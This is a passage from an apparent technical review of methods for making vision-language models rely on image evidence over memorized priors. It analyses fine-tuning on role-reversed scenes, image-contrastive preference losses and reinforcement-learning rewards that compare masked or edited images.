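About two-fifths of the gain remained in each case, which is some evidence that training on one kind of edit helps with another. But this evidence concerns fine distinctions between captions, such as "red apple" and "green apple". Both are normal, so a model does not have to overcome a strong prior to distinguish them.

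### Fine-tuning on scenes with reversed roles

Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, trained models on true conflict images. Their dataset, CAIT, has 400 pictures in which the usual roles are reversed, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The model has to choose between two sentences that differ only in who acts on whom. The process for making the pictures is unusually well documented:

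1. The team compiled a list of 318 verbs, such as "chase", that describe a visible action and change meaning when the two participants trade places. They excluded verbs such as "play with", which mean the same either way round.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten pairs of sentences for each verb, one normal ("a tiger is chasing a rabbit") and one reversed.
3. A person discarded reversals that made no sense. For the rest, the person chose a realistic or cartoon style and decided whether animals or objects should have human features.
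4. GPT-4o-mini expanded each reversed sentence into a detailed description.
5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew the picture from that description.
6. People reviewed the results and removed ambiguous pictures.
7. The normal and reversed sentences became the two answer options.

The human review is essential because the automatic check could not detect the reversal. Ling and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its caption, and the average similarity was 0.295 for both the correct sentence and the one with the roles swapped. CLIP could therefore confirm that a picture contained a rabbit and a tiger, but not which animal was chasing the other.

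Some ambiguous pictures probably remain. In one example, a boy is meant to be guiding his parent, but according to the model's description, the two are running hand in hand with the boy slightly ahead. Five people who took the test averaged 94.8%.

Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the correct sentence only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. When it described each picture in its own words and a stronger model used the description to choose a sentence, the choice was correct 66.0% of the time, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have recognized more in the pictures than its own score reflects.

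Ling and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-VL models on 60% of the scenes, or 240 pictures, and tested them on the other 160. They used LoRA and kept the image encoder fixed.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.0% | 58.1% |

Despite these large gains, the trained 7B model may be no better than chance. It scored 57.5%, guessing would give 50%, and with only 160 test pictures the margin of error is almost 8 points. Training clearly reduced the models' preference for the normal sentence, but it is much less clear that they learned to see who was chasing whom.

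A model could also get a perfect score on the test without looking at the pictures. The unusual sentence is the correct answer in all 400 scenes, so the model would only need to learn to choose the less plausible option every time. Neither the training nor the test included ordinary pictures, which would have exposed this habit. They would have been easy to add, because the second step already produces a normal sentence for every scene. Ling and colleagues do not report any side effects of the training, such as lower accuracy on everyday images.

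Part of the gain may come from a preference for one option letter. After training, the 7B model's F1 score was only 0.473, compared with an accuracy of 0.575. F1 usually falls below accuracy when a model does much worse on one option than the other, so the model probably favoured one letter. Its accuracies before and after training also add up to exactly 100%. A switch from always choosing A to always choosing B could produce these accuracies, but the F1 scores don't fit such a complete switch.

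The training and test scenes were also closely related, since they came from the same generator and process, which could produce several scenes for one verb. The published examples include both a boy guiding a parent and a girl guiding her father. Ling and colleagues do not say whether they kept all scenes with the same verb in the same set, so a model may have trained on one of these scenes and been tested on the other.

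Changing the prompt improved a newer model more than training improved these two. Ling and colleagues asked models to describe the picture, compare it with both sentences and consider that the scene might be uncommon. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 38.0% to 75.0%. The same prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only to 53.8%, so the older model may have had more trouble seeing the action.

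### How far the tests were from the training data

The four distances from training data range from new pictures of the same edit to rare photographs. They were designed for conflict images, so the older studies fit them only loosely.

| Study | Training | Test | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Pairs of similar photographs | New pairs collected in the same way | New pictures, with no edits |
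| Chen and colleagues, Gokhale and colleagues | Masked or edited photographs | Unedited photographs with different usual answers | Real photographs, but mostly of ordinary scenes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Edited objects, attributes and relations | Captions with the same kinds of change | New objects; a held-out kind in one experiment |
| Ling and colleagues | 240 scenes with reversed roles | 160 scenes from the same set | Between new pictures and new objects |

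The gains from CSS and *MUTANT* carried over from edited pictures to real photographs, a transfer that many later methods have not been tested for. But the photographs rarely contradicted common knowledge. To answer "skiing" instead of "tennis", a model had to overcome a pattern in its training questions, not a memorized fact about the world. *MUTANT* trained models on images of blue bananas, but its VQA-CP results do not show whether the models would recognize one at test time.

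Ling and colleagues tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge but closely resemble the training data. Alam set a harder test by moving from drawn animals to photo-realistic ones, though the gains there were mostly limited to counting legs.

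## Preference training on pairs of images

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization can directly lower the probability of a memorized answer, because each example includes a wrong version. Researchers have built the wrong version either by keeping the image and rejecting the memorized answer, or by keeping the answer and rejecting an image that does not support it.

### Two losses

Both losses measure how far training has moved the model from a fixed copy of itself. For an answer $y$, an image $I$ and a question $q$, let

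$$r(y, I) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I, q)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the copy. The value starts at zero, rises when training makes the answer more likely for that image and falls when training makes it less likely.

With the image fixed, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a particular choice of rejected answer:

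$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+, I) - r(y^-, I)\,]\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that fits the image, and $y^-$ is the answer from memory. The logistic function $\sigma$ and the constant $\beta$ are the same as in the plain DPO loss. Suppose $I$ is the three-legged peacock, and the copy gives "three" a probability of 0.1 and "two" a probability of 0.9. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, $r$ is $\ln 6 = 1.79$ for "three" and $\ln(0.4/0.9) = -0.81$ for "two". With $\beta = 0.1$, the value most of these studies use, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57.

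With the answer fixed, the loss compares two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y, I^+) - r(y, I^-)\,]\big)$$

The image $I^+$ supports the answer $y$ and $I^-$ does not. Let $y$ be "three", $I^+$ a picture of the three-legged peacock and $I^-$ a picture of an ordinary one, and suppose the copy gives "three" a probability of 0.1 for both images. If training raises the model's probability to 0.6 for the three-legged peacock and lowers it to 0.05 for the ordinary one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58.

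A model can lower the first loss without using the image. If it learned to answer "three" for every peacock, that loss would fall just as much as if it had learned to count. The second loss would stay at 0.69, because the probability of "three" would have risen equally for both images.

In an ordinary preference pair, both answers are about the same image, so a model can lower the loss by learning which kind of wording people prefer. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 such pairs with every image removed. It scored about the same on a hallucination test as when they trained it with the images.

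### Rejecting the answer from memory

The simplest way to find out what a model would say from memory is to hide the picture and ask. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, used this to make preference pairs without any human labels. Their starting point was M3ID, a way of choosing words that strengthens the influence of the image. If $l_c$ is the log-probability of the next token with the image and $l_u$ the log-probability without it, M3ID replaces $l_c$ with

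$$l_c + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c - l_u), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The correction grows with the position $t$ of the token, because Favero and colleagues found that the image has less influence on a description as the description gets longer. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the multiplier is zero at the start and about 1.7 at the fiftieth token. M3ID skips the correction when the model is confident about the next token, since words such as "of" do not depend on the picture.

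For the preference version, the model wrote the preferred description with M3ID and the rejected one without the image. Both continued from a first sentence the model had written with the image, because a description written entirely without it would have been too easy to tell apart from the preferred one. Favero and colleagues trained two LLaVA models on 10,000 of these pairs and tested them on ordinary photographs. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 17.5% to 13.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 18.5% to 12.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model. M3ID alone, without training, reduced these shares to 13.8% and 13.2%.

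Training helped more on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in the picture. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3% with M3ID, and to 74.4% with both M3ID and preference training. With both, it answered "yes" 69% of the time, down from 84% originally, which accounts for part of the gain.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, dealt with a problem in this kind of data: an answer from memory is often right. Without the picture, a model may guess that a bear is brown. That is a good rejected answer for a photograph of a polar bear, but not for one of a brown bear. Their method, NaPO, reduces the influence of pairs that may be mislabelled. If $s$ is the value of $\sigma(\cdot)$ in the first loss, NaPO replaces $-\log s$ with

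$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1 - s^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss. For larger $q$, it reduces each pair's weight in training by multiplying it by $s^q$. If training on other examples has moved the model strongly against a pair's label, so that $s = 0.1$, the ordinary loss gives that pair a weight of 0.90, while $q = 0.5$ gives it a weight of 0.28. Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand and found that mislabelled pairs tended to have a smaller gap in probability between the two answers. NaPO therefore sets a higher $q$ for batches with small gaps.

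They added two rejected answers to each question in RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset. The model generated one with the image hidden and the other with the question hidden. The second is meant to discourage irrelevant description. Generating the new answers took 24 hours on eight GPUs. The training photographs were not conflict images, but one of the tests, VLind-Bench, uses them. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the columns marked "text", a sentence also describes the odd fact, while in those marked "picture", only the image shows it.

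| Training | 7B, text | 7B, picture | 13B, text | 13B, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 20.9% |
| DPO on RLAIF-V | 39.4% | 25.4% | 37.1% | 21.2% |
| mDPO on RLAIF-V | 0.3% | 0.4% | 32.8% | 16.9% |
| NaPO with the added answers | 58.9% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 25.1% |

On the smaller model, NaPO beat ordinary DPO by 18.6 points on the picture questions. But the model started at exactly zero, which suggests a problem other than memory. Each case pairs a true statement with a false one, so a model that gives the same verdict every time scores zero. Training on ordinary preference data that didn't target memory raised the score to 25.4%. Much of the improvement may come from the model no longer giving the same verdict every time.

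The larger model already scored above zero before training, and its score on the picture questions rose by only 4.2 points. When the text stated the odd fact, its score rose by 10.6 points. Lee and colleagues use that condition to filter out cases in which a model rejects the odd fact even when the text states it. Zhang and colleagues seem to have used unfiltered scores, since the untrained 13B model's 20.9% matches its raw accuracy in the original benchmark and not its much higher filtered score. The larger model may therefore have become more willing to accept strange statements without relying more on the picture.

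The added answers and the new loss both seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same as for RLAIF-V, the 7B model still scored 40.9% on the picture questions. With the added answers but the ordinary loss, it scored 32.2%. They also concluded that answers written without the image (blind answers) reduced reliance on memory more than answers written without the question. That is less certain, because two tables give different scores, 31.4% and 41.4%, for what appears to be the same run without the blind answers. The score with the blind answers alone was 36.4%, between those two.

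### Images built to cause a hallucination

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately created images for which the answer from memory would be wrong. They took 8,000 photographs, used an object detector to find familiar objects, and covered one kind of object at a time until the detector no longer found it. The model then described each masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object, such as a covered sink in a kitchen, the picture counted as a "hallucination-inducing image".

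In the main method, the image stays fixed and the model learns to prefer one of two sentences that continue the same description. The rejected sentence mentions something the detector cannot find. Rejecting single sentences works better than rejecting whole descriptions, which also contain much that is true. Before training, 52.7% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on Object HalBench, a test with ordinary photographs, contained an invented object. Training on whole descriptions reduced the rate to 12.5%, and training on single sentences reduced it to 4.0%.

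Yang and colleagues explain the method by splitting the odds that a model reports an object into two factors. If $z$ is 1 when the model reports the object and 0 when it does not, $v$ is the image and $x$ the text so far, then

$$\frac{p(z=1 \mid x, v)}{p(z=0 \mid x, v)} = \frac{p(v \mid z=1, x)}{p(v \mid z=0, x)} \cdot \frac{p(z=1 \mid x)}{p(z=0 \mid x)}$$

The first factor is the evidence from the image, and the second is the prior. Suppose the prior odds of a sink in a kitchen are 9 to 1, and the masked picture favours "no sink" by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 1, so the model reports a sink 75% of the time. Training could reduce this to 25% by making the model treat the picture as favouring "no sink" by 27 to 1, or by cutting the prior odds to 1 to 1. The training does not determine which change occurs, since both give the same result on this picture. In a kitchen too dark to show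 anything, the first model would still report a sink 90% of the time, and the second 50%.

To test the trained models, Yang and colleagues masked objects in a separate set of photographs and kept about 800 pictures that had misled several models. This benchmark, MOH, does use conflict images, because the scene suggests an object that is not visible.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Says the object is there when asked | Mentions it in a description |
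|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| Objects masked at random | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Objects the model tends to invent | 28.1% | 18.8% |

It clearly helped to choose objects that the model itself tends to invent. Newer models also benefited, though mostly in descriptions. The rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the missing object fell from 47.0% to 17.4% in descriptions, and from an already low 3.6% to 2.2% when it was asked directly.

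However, the test is very similar to the training data. The photographs are new, but the same detector and masking procedure produced both sets, so a model could learn not to name typical objects when part of a picture is covered. In one published example, the trained model describes the area around a tree trunk as a black background, apparently treating the mask as part of the scene. The model rarely invents objects in ordinary photographs, so it learned more than to recognize masks. But those photographs don't test whether it would report something that contradicts facts it has memorized.

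### Cropped and corrupted images

Wang and colleagues responded to their own experiment with mDPO, the method that later studies most often use for comparison. It adds the second loss to ordinary DPO, using a random crop of less than 20% of the photograph as the rejected image. This loss trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely with the full photograph than with the crop.

This loss depends only on a difference, so the model can also lower it by making the right answer less likely. In the peacock example, suppose the probability of "three" falls from 0.10 to 0.08 for the three-legged bird and to 0.01 for the ordinary one. The loss drops to 0.59, even though the model is now less likely to answer correctly. mDPO therefore adds an anchor term:

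$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y, I^+) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the value Wang and colleagues used, this term is lower when training has made the right answer more likely for the full image. It discourages the bad solution but does not rule it out. In the example, the sum of the image loss and the anchor starts at 1.39 and still falls to 1.30 when "three" becomes less likely. The sum falls further, to 1.18, when the probability of "three" rises to 0.6 for the altered bird and drops to 0.05 for the ordinary one.

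Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 preference pairs and tested them on three general hallucination tests, none based on conflict images. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from zero to six, Bunny scored 2.11 before training, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. LLaVA's scores were 2.19, 2.14 and 2.39. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the picture, scoring 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. On another test, its descriptions mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the picture, down from 75.6% before training, so it may have avoided some errors by leaving things out.

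In Zhang and colleagues' tests on VLind-Bench, mDPO left the 7B model near zero and lowered the 13B model's score on the picture questions from 20.9% to 16.9%. In the same experiments, mDPO beat ordinary DPO on MMHalBench, slightly for the 7B model and clearly for the 13B model. A method can therefore reduce ordinary hallucinations without helping a model answer according to an unusual picture.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, tested a related method, Image-DPO, on their own conflict images. Their benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each paired with three generated pictures, one that fits the usual answer and two that contradict it. For example, a model might be told that screwdrivers tighten screws and then asked which tool in the image is turning a screw. The correct answer could be a screwdriver, a hammer or scissors, depending on the picture.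 People answered correctly for about 98% of the unusual pictures, and GPT-4o for 66.2%. Without the pictures, GPT-4o gave the usual answer 92% of the time and never gave an unusual one.

To create the training data, a vision-language model chose how to edit or regenerate existing photographs and wrote a question and answer about each new picture. Software then blurred the picture, pixelated it, or edited its content, and the damaged version became the rejected image for the same answer. Luo and colleagues prove that their loss is an upper bound on a standard reinforcement learning objective, which justifies minimizing it but does not show which features of the image a model will use. Their published formula compares the probability ratios without taking logarithms, possibly a misprint.

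| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unusual pictures | Usual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| DPO on good and bad answers (Text-DPO) | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| HA-DPO, an earlier method using hallucinated answers | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 75.0% |

The gain on unusual pictures was 4.5 points, or 27 of 600 questions. Image-DPO beat HA-DPO by only seven questions, which could easily be chance. When Luo and colleagues removed the opening sentence that hints at the usual answer, the gain shrank to 1.7 points. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 2.8 points with the hint and 1.0 without it.

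A third model, Cambrian-8B, improved much more, from 8.7% to 20.8%. But before training, it failed to give the required one-word answer in 62% of cases, and by Luo and colleagues' count it would have scored about 48% if they had accepted longer answers that were correct in context. Part of its gain may therefore come from following the answer format more often.

The LLaVA gains are small, but they are useful evidence. Luo and colleagues did not design the training pictures to contradict common knowledge, and the test pictures came from different image generators. Accuracy also rose on the usual pictures, so the model had not simply learned to prefer strange answers.

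### Edits that change one detail

Even with the same loss, a model learns different things depending on whether the rejected image is damaged or carefully edited. If the rejected image is a peacock with its legs cropped out, the model only has to learn that an answer about legs needs an image that shows them. It has to learn that the answer depends on the number of legs when the rejected image shows an otherwise identical peacock with a different number.

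Training on crops can also teach the model something false. Say the full picture shows an ordinary peacock, so the correct leg count is "two". If the crop leaves out the legs, "two" is still the best guess, but the loss makes it less likely. If the image is instead edited to show three legs, "two" is wrong, so lowering its probability is correct.

In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built both their dataset and their loss around small, meaningful edits. The dataset, MVC, has 11,149 pairs of images from two earlier collections. The images in each pair differ in one object, attribute, number or position. For example, a woman sweeping the floor has blonde hair in one caption and black hair in the other. Wu and colleagues kept pairs that are encoded similarly by the type of image encoder used in vision-language models but differently by DINOv2, an encoder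 trained only on images. GPT-4o then turned each pair's captions into a question with a different answer for each image.

The loss, S-VCO, uses the model without an image as a halfway point. Let $y_1$ be the answer that fits image $I_1$, let $I_2$ be the other image, and let $\varnothing$ mean no image. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(1,2) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[r(y_1, I_1) - r(y_1, \varnothing)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta[r(y_1, \varnothing) - r(y_1, I_2)]\big)$$

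The first term makes the answer more likely with the right image than with no image, and the second makes it less likely with the wrong image than with no image. Training then swaps the two images and uses the second answer, so each image is preferred for its own answer and rejected for the other. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}(1,2) + \mathcal{L}(2,1)$.

Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next-Interleave, on 10,909 pairs. They tested the models on eight benchmarks covering hallucination, visual detail, reading and general knowledge, but none with conflict images. On their hallucination test, the error rate fell from 57% to 46% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 46% to 35% for LLaVA-Next-Interleave. Averaged over all measures, the relative improvements were 12.2% and 8.6%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they chose the best saved version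 of each model using the same benchmarks.

Their comparisons for LLaVA-Next-Interleave help to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss:

| Training | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| DPO on ordinary preference pairs | −0.1% |
| mDPO on ordinary preference pairs | +1.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both sides of MVC | −2.0% |
| DPO on MVC | +4.7% |
| One-sided version of the new loss on MVC | +6.0% |
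| S-VCO on unfiltered pairs | +6.8% |
| S-VCO on MVC | +8.6% |

More than half of the full gain came from ordinary DPO with the image fixed, when the two answers differed in a visible detail. The choice of pairs therefore matters at least as much as the choice between the two constructions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same images and answers made the model slightly worse, which suggests that the model needed the explicit contrast. The extra benefit of the symmetric loss is harder to interpret because this loss also uses the second answer of every pair, which gives the model more to learn from.

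MVC contains few images that contradict common knowledge. Blonde and black hair are both normal, for example, so a model can succeed by looking more closely, without overcoming a strong prior. The results are good evidence that training on small edits improves attention to detail, but they do not show that the trained models would correctly count the legs of a three-legged peacock.

### Comparing the rejected images directly

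Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of rejected image while keeping the rest of mDPO the same. The table also includes a version without the image loss.

| Rejected image for Bunny | MMHalBench score | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| Unrelated photograph | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| Standard image distortions | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7% |
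| Crop of less than 20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |

Using an unrelated photograph as the rejected image produced three-quarters of the gain on MMHalBench, so most of that improvement required only learning to match the answer to roughly the right picture. It did not reduce invented objects in descriptions, which required a rejected image that resembled the original. None of the rejected images changed one fact and left the rest intact, so the comparison does not test the effect of a meaningful edit.

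Yang and colleagues did try such edits in the second construction. They added pairs of original and masked photographs to SENTINEL, an earlier method that trains on preferred and rejected sentences. On MOH, the share of descriptions that mentioned the missing object fell from 38.8% to 8.6%, lower than with their main method. With mDPO, which uses crops, the share was 53.2%. The training data also differed, and the masks matched those in the test, so this comparison favours masking.

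But accuracy fell slightly on other tasks compared with SENTINEL alone, from 78.4% to 77.0% on ordinary questions about photographs and from 69.2% to 67.9% on science questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the training loss handles long answers. If a description mentions a fridge, a stove and a sink, and only the sink is covered in the image, the loss still makes the whole description less likely, including the parts about the fridge and the stove. One-word answers, or answers that differ only in the edited detail, would avoid this problem.

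The type of rejected image mattered less in tests of a newer model. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three rejected images for each answer, all ordinary photographs chosen to differ from the original in varied ways. The training set had just over 5,000 preference examples. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average change over five general benchmarks was +5.4% with these photographs, −0.4% with random ones and −1.2% with mDPO. Ordinary DPO, which uses no rejected images, achieved +3.9%, so a poorly chosen rejected image can be worse than none, at least for a model that already does fairly well. Accuracy on HallusionBench, one of the five, was 70.5% before training and between 69.5% and 71.2% after training with four different mixtures of selected, similar, cropped and noisy images.

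### Could the model be detecting the edit?

Wu and colleagues object that earlier methods let a model reject an image because it looks unrealistic, without checking whether it fits the answer. Cropped and blurred images are easy to recognize, and edited ones may contain traces of the editing tool. If the rejected image is always the damaged one, the model can lower the loss just by making every answer less likely for damaged images.

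Luo and colleagues' experiments partly address this. They trained LLaVA on good and bad answers using the same damaged pictures as in Image-DPO. Accuracy on the unusual pictures was 31.0%, compared with 34.2% for Image-DPO, so exposure to damaged images was not enough to produce the gain. But both answers in this control belong to the same damaged picture, so training did not reward telling damaged pictures from intact ones. The results on ViLP itself are stronger evidence, because all its pictures are generated and undamaged, and a model could not find the answer by recognizing damage.

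Symmetric training removes the simplest form of the shortcut. Suppose a model halves the probability of every answer whenever a picture looks edited. With $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the one-sided image loss from 0.693 to 0.659. Symmetric training adds a second loss in which the edited picture is the preferred one, and halving the probabilities raises that loss from 0.693 to 0.728. The two losses now add up to 1.388, slightly above the starting value of 1.386, so halving the probabilities no longer reduces the total loss.

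This reply works less well for conflict images. If only the pictures with unusual facts are edited, the model can still use the shortcut of adding one leg to the usual number whenever a picture looks edited. This makes "two" more likely for the ordinary peacock and "three" more likely for the altered one, as the symmetric loss requires.

MVC is less exposed to this problem because neither image in its pairs is usually the strange one. Wu and colleagues report that its 3,041 position pairs also do not rely on image generation. Li and colleagues' rejected images are real photographs, so they have no editing traces, but photographs that differ in just one unusual fact are hard to find. A safer design for conflict images would add pairs in which an editor turns an unusual picture into an ordinary one, so that editing traces appear equally often with "two" and "three".

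## Rewards and distillation that compare two versions of an image

Rewarding correct answers can also reinforce lucky guesses. *Evidence-RL* (August 2026) gives an example in which two sampled responses to a question about a car's wheels both gave the correct answer, "4". In one, the model reasoned that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back. In the other, it counted one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare in the picture. A correctness reward gives both responses the same score, so GRPO reinforces the guess as much as the count.

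Training on images that contradict memorized facts would penalize guessing from memory, but most training questions are about ordinary photographs, where such guesses are usually right. Several newer methods therefore compare the model's behaviour on two versions of an image. Some hide part of the image in the second version, and others edit it so that the correct answer changes.

The comparison helps only if it gives different scores to different answers to the same question. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, explain why in a study of models that watch video. Suppose that a model does better on a video than on a scrambled copy, and every correct answer therefore earns a bonus $C$. Let $c_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ in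 the group. The advantage of each answer is then

$$\frac{(1+C)(c_i-\bar{c})}{(1+C)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i-\bar{c}}{\sigma_c}$$

The bonus cancels. If two of eight answers are right, each has an advantage of about +1.7 whether the bonus is 0 or 10.

Du and colleagues avoid this by training on answers to both videos. If the question is which way a car moves, they mirror the video and reward any answer that differs from the answer to the original video. If the question is about the car's colour, they reward an answer that stays the same. This requires no new labels, but a wrong answer to the mirrored video can also earn the reward if it differs from the original answer.

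### Comparing the picture with a blank or masked one

The simplest second version is no picture at all. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, keep the image in the input but stop the text tokens from attending to it in every layer of the decoder. For an answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $I$, they define the visual information gain as

$$\mathrm{VIG}(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, q)}$$

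where $\varnothing$ stands for the blocked image. Ma and colleagues use the same name for a difference in log-odds. Xiao and colleagues combine ordinary DPO with a preference loss on images, in which the blocked view is the rejected image. They multiply this second loss by $1 - \tanh|\mathrm{VIG}(y)|$, so it has little effect on answers that already depend on the image. An answer with a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.5 without it has a weight of 0.82. If the probability without the image is 0.05, the weight is only 0.01.

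On their project page, Xiao and colleagues report that their method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 4.1 points on the adversarial part of POPE, where the questions are about objects that are likely to appear in an image but are absent. The method also matched a competing one with a quarter of the preference data.

Blocking the image exposes priors that come from the question, but it can miss recall that the image triggers. Suppose the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" Without the image, a model might give "two" a probability of 0.2, since many familiar animals have four legs. If it then sees the image, recognizes a peacock and recalls that peacocks have two legs, the probability might rise to 0.9. The information gain is 1.5, even though the model has not counted the legs.

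Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced PAPO, which hides a random 60% of the image instead of all of it. PAPO adds a term to the GRPO objective $\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$ that rewards a difference between the model's output probabilities for the full image and for the masked one, $I_{\mathrm{mask}}$:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big]$$

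Here $o$ is the model's output, $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PAPO estimates the divergence as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the probability of the output with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. The estimate is zero when masking doesn't change the output's probability. It is 1.61 when the full image makes the output four times as likely and 0.64 when it makes the output a quarter as likely. The term therefore rewards any sensitivity to the image, whether or not the answer is correct.

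Because the term has no upper limit, a model can also exploit it. When Wang and colleagues doubled $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 34.4%. A larger model collapsed in a similar way, filling its reasoning with unrelated words. Penalizing uncertainty in the model's word choices, for both the masked and unmasked image, prevented the collapse at moderate values of $\gamma$ but not at 0.04.

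With suitable settings, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on tests of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and counting to 61.7%, compared with 58.8% for GRPO alone. Accuracy on counting objects in virtual scenes rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. These tests did not target images that contradict memorized facts. Masking random parts of the image worked better than masking the most prominent objects. Wang and colleagues think that masking prominent objects may teach a model to attend to every object indiscriminately.

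### Hiding the evidence and measuring the drop

*Evidence-RL* takes the opposite view and hides the part of the picture that should contain the evidence. For each sampled answer, the method takes an evidence region $\Omega^{\mathrm{ev}}$ and three other regions of the same size that barely overlap with it. It hides one region at a time by replacing its image tokens with the average of neighbouring tokens. The sensitivity of answer $y$ to region $\Omega$ is the resulting drop in log-probability:

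$$s(\Omega) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid I_{-\Omega}, q)}$$

where $I_{-\Omega}$ is the image with that region hidden. The evidence margin compares the drop for the evidence region with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the other three drops:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega^{\mathrm{ev}}) - \mu(s^{\mathrm{non}})}{\sigma(s^{\mathrm{non}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

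The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the answer depends more on the evidence region than on the others. Finally, the method multiplies the score for a correct answer, $R_{\mathrm{ans}}$, by a gate $g(m)$ and adds a small bonus:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{ans}}\, g(m) + 0.1\,m, \qquad g(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right)$$

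For example, a model might correctly answer "two" when asked how many legs an ordinary peacock has. Hiding three patches of background in turn might lower the log-probability of "two" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If the model counted the legs, hiding them might lower the log-probability by 1.1, which gives a margin of 1.00 and a fully open gate. If it answered from memory, hiding them might lower the log-probability by only 0.15, which gives a margin of −0.55 and a gate of 0.004, so the model gets almost no credit for its correct answer.

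In the published car example, the guess has a gate of 0.18 and a total reward of 0.11, while the count has a gate of 1.00 and a total reward of 0.78. An answer score of about 0.70 reproduces these numbers, with margins of about −0.15 for the guess and 0.8 for the count. If these were the only two answers in a group, the guess would have an advantage of −1 and the count +1, whereas a correctness reward would give both an advantage of zero.

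According to the paper, correctness still has the most influence on training, but the formula allows exceptions. In the peacock example, the recalled "two" earns a total of −0.05 even with an answer score of 1, which ranks it below a wrong answer with a margin of zero, which earns 0. The gate is also very sensitive to small differences. If hiding the legs lowered the log-probability by 0.19 instead of 0.15, the gate would rise from 0.004 to 0.23. The standard deviation that sets this scale comes from only three regions.

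Measurements on an untrained model suggest that the signal is real but noisy. Hiding the evidence region mattered more than hiding other regions in 63.4% of cases for counting questions and 55.0% for questions about whether an object was present. With blank pictures, these rates fell below 50%. When the researchers used the box of a randomly chosen object as the evidence region, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015.

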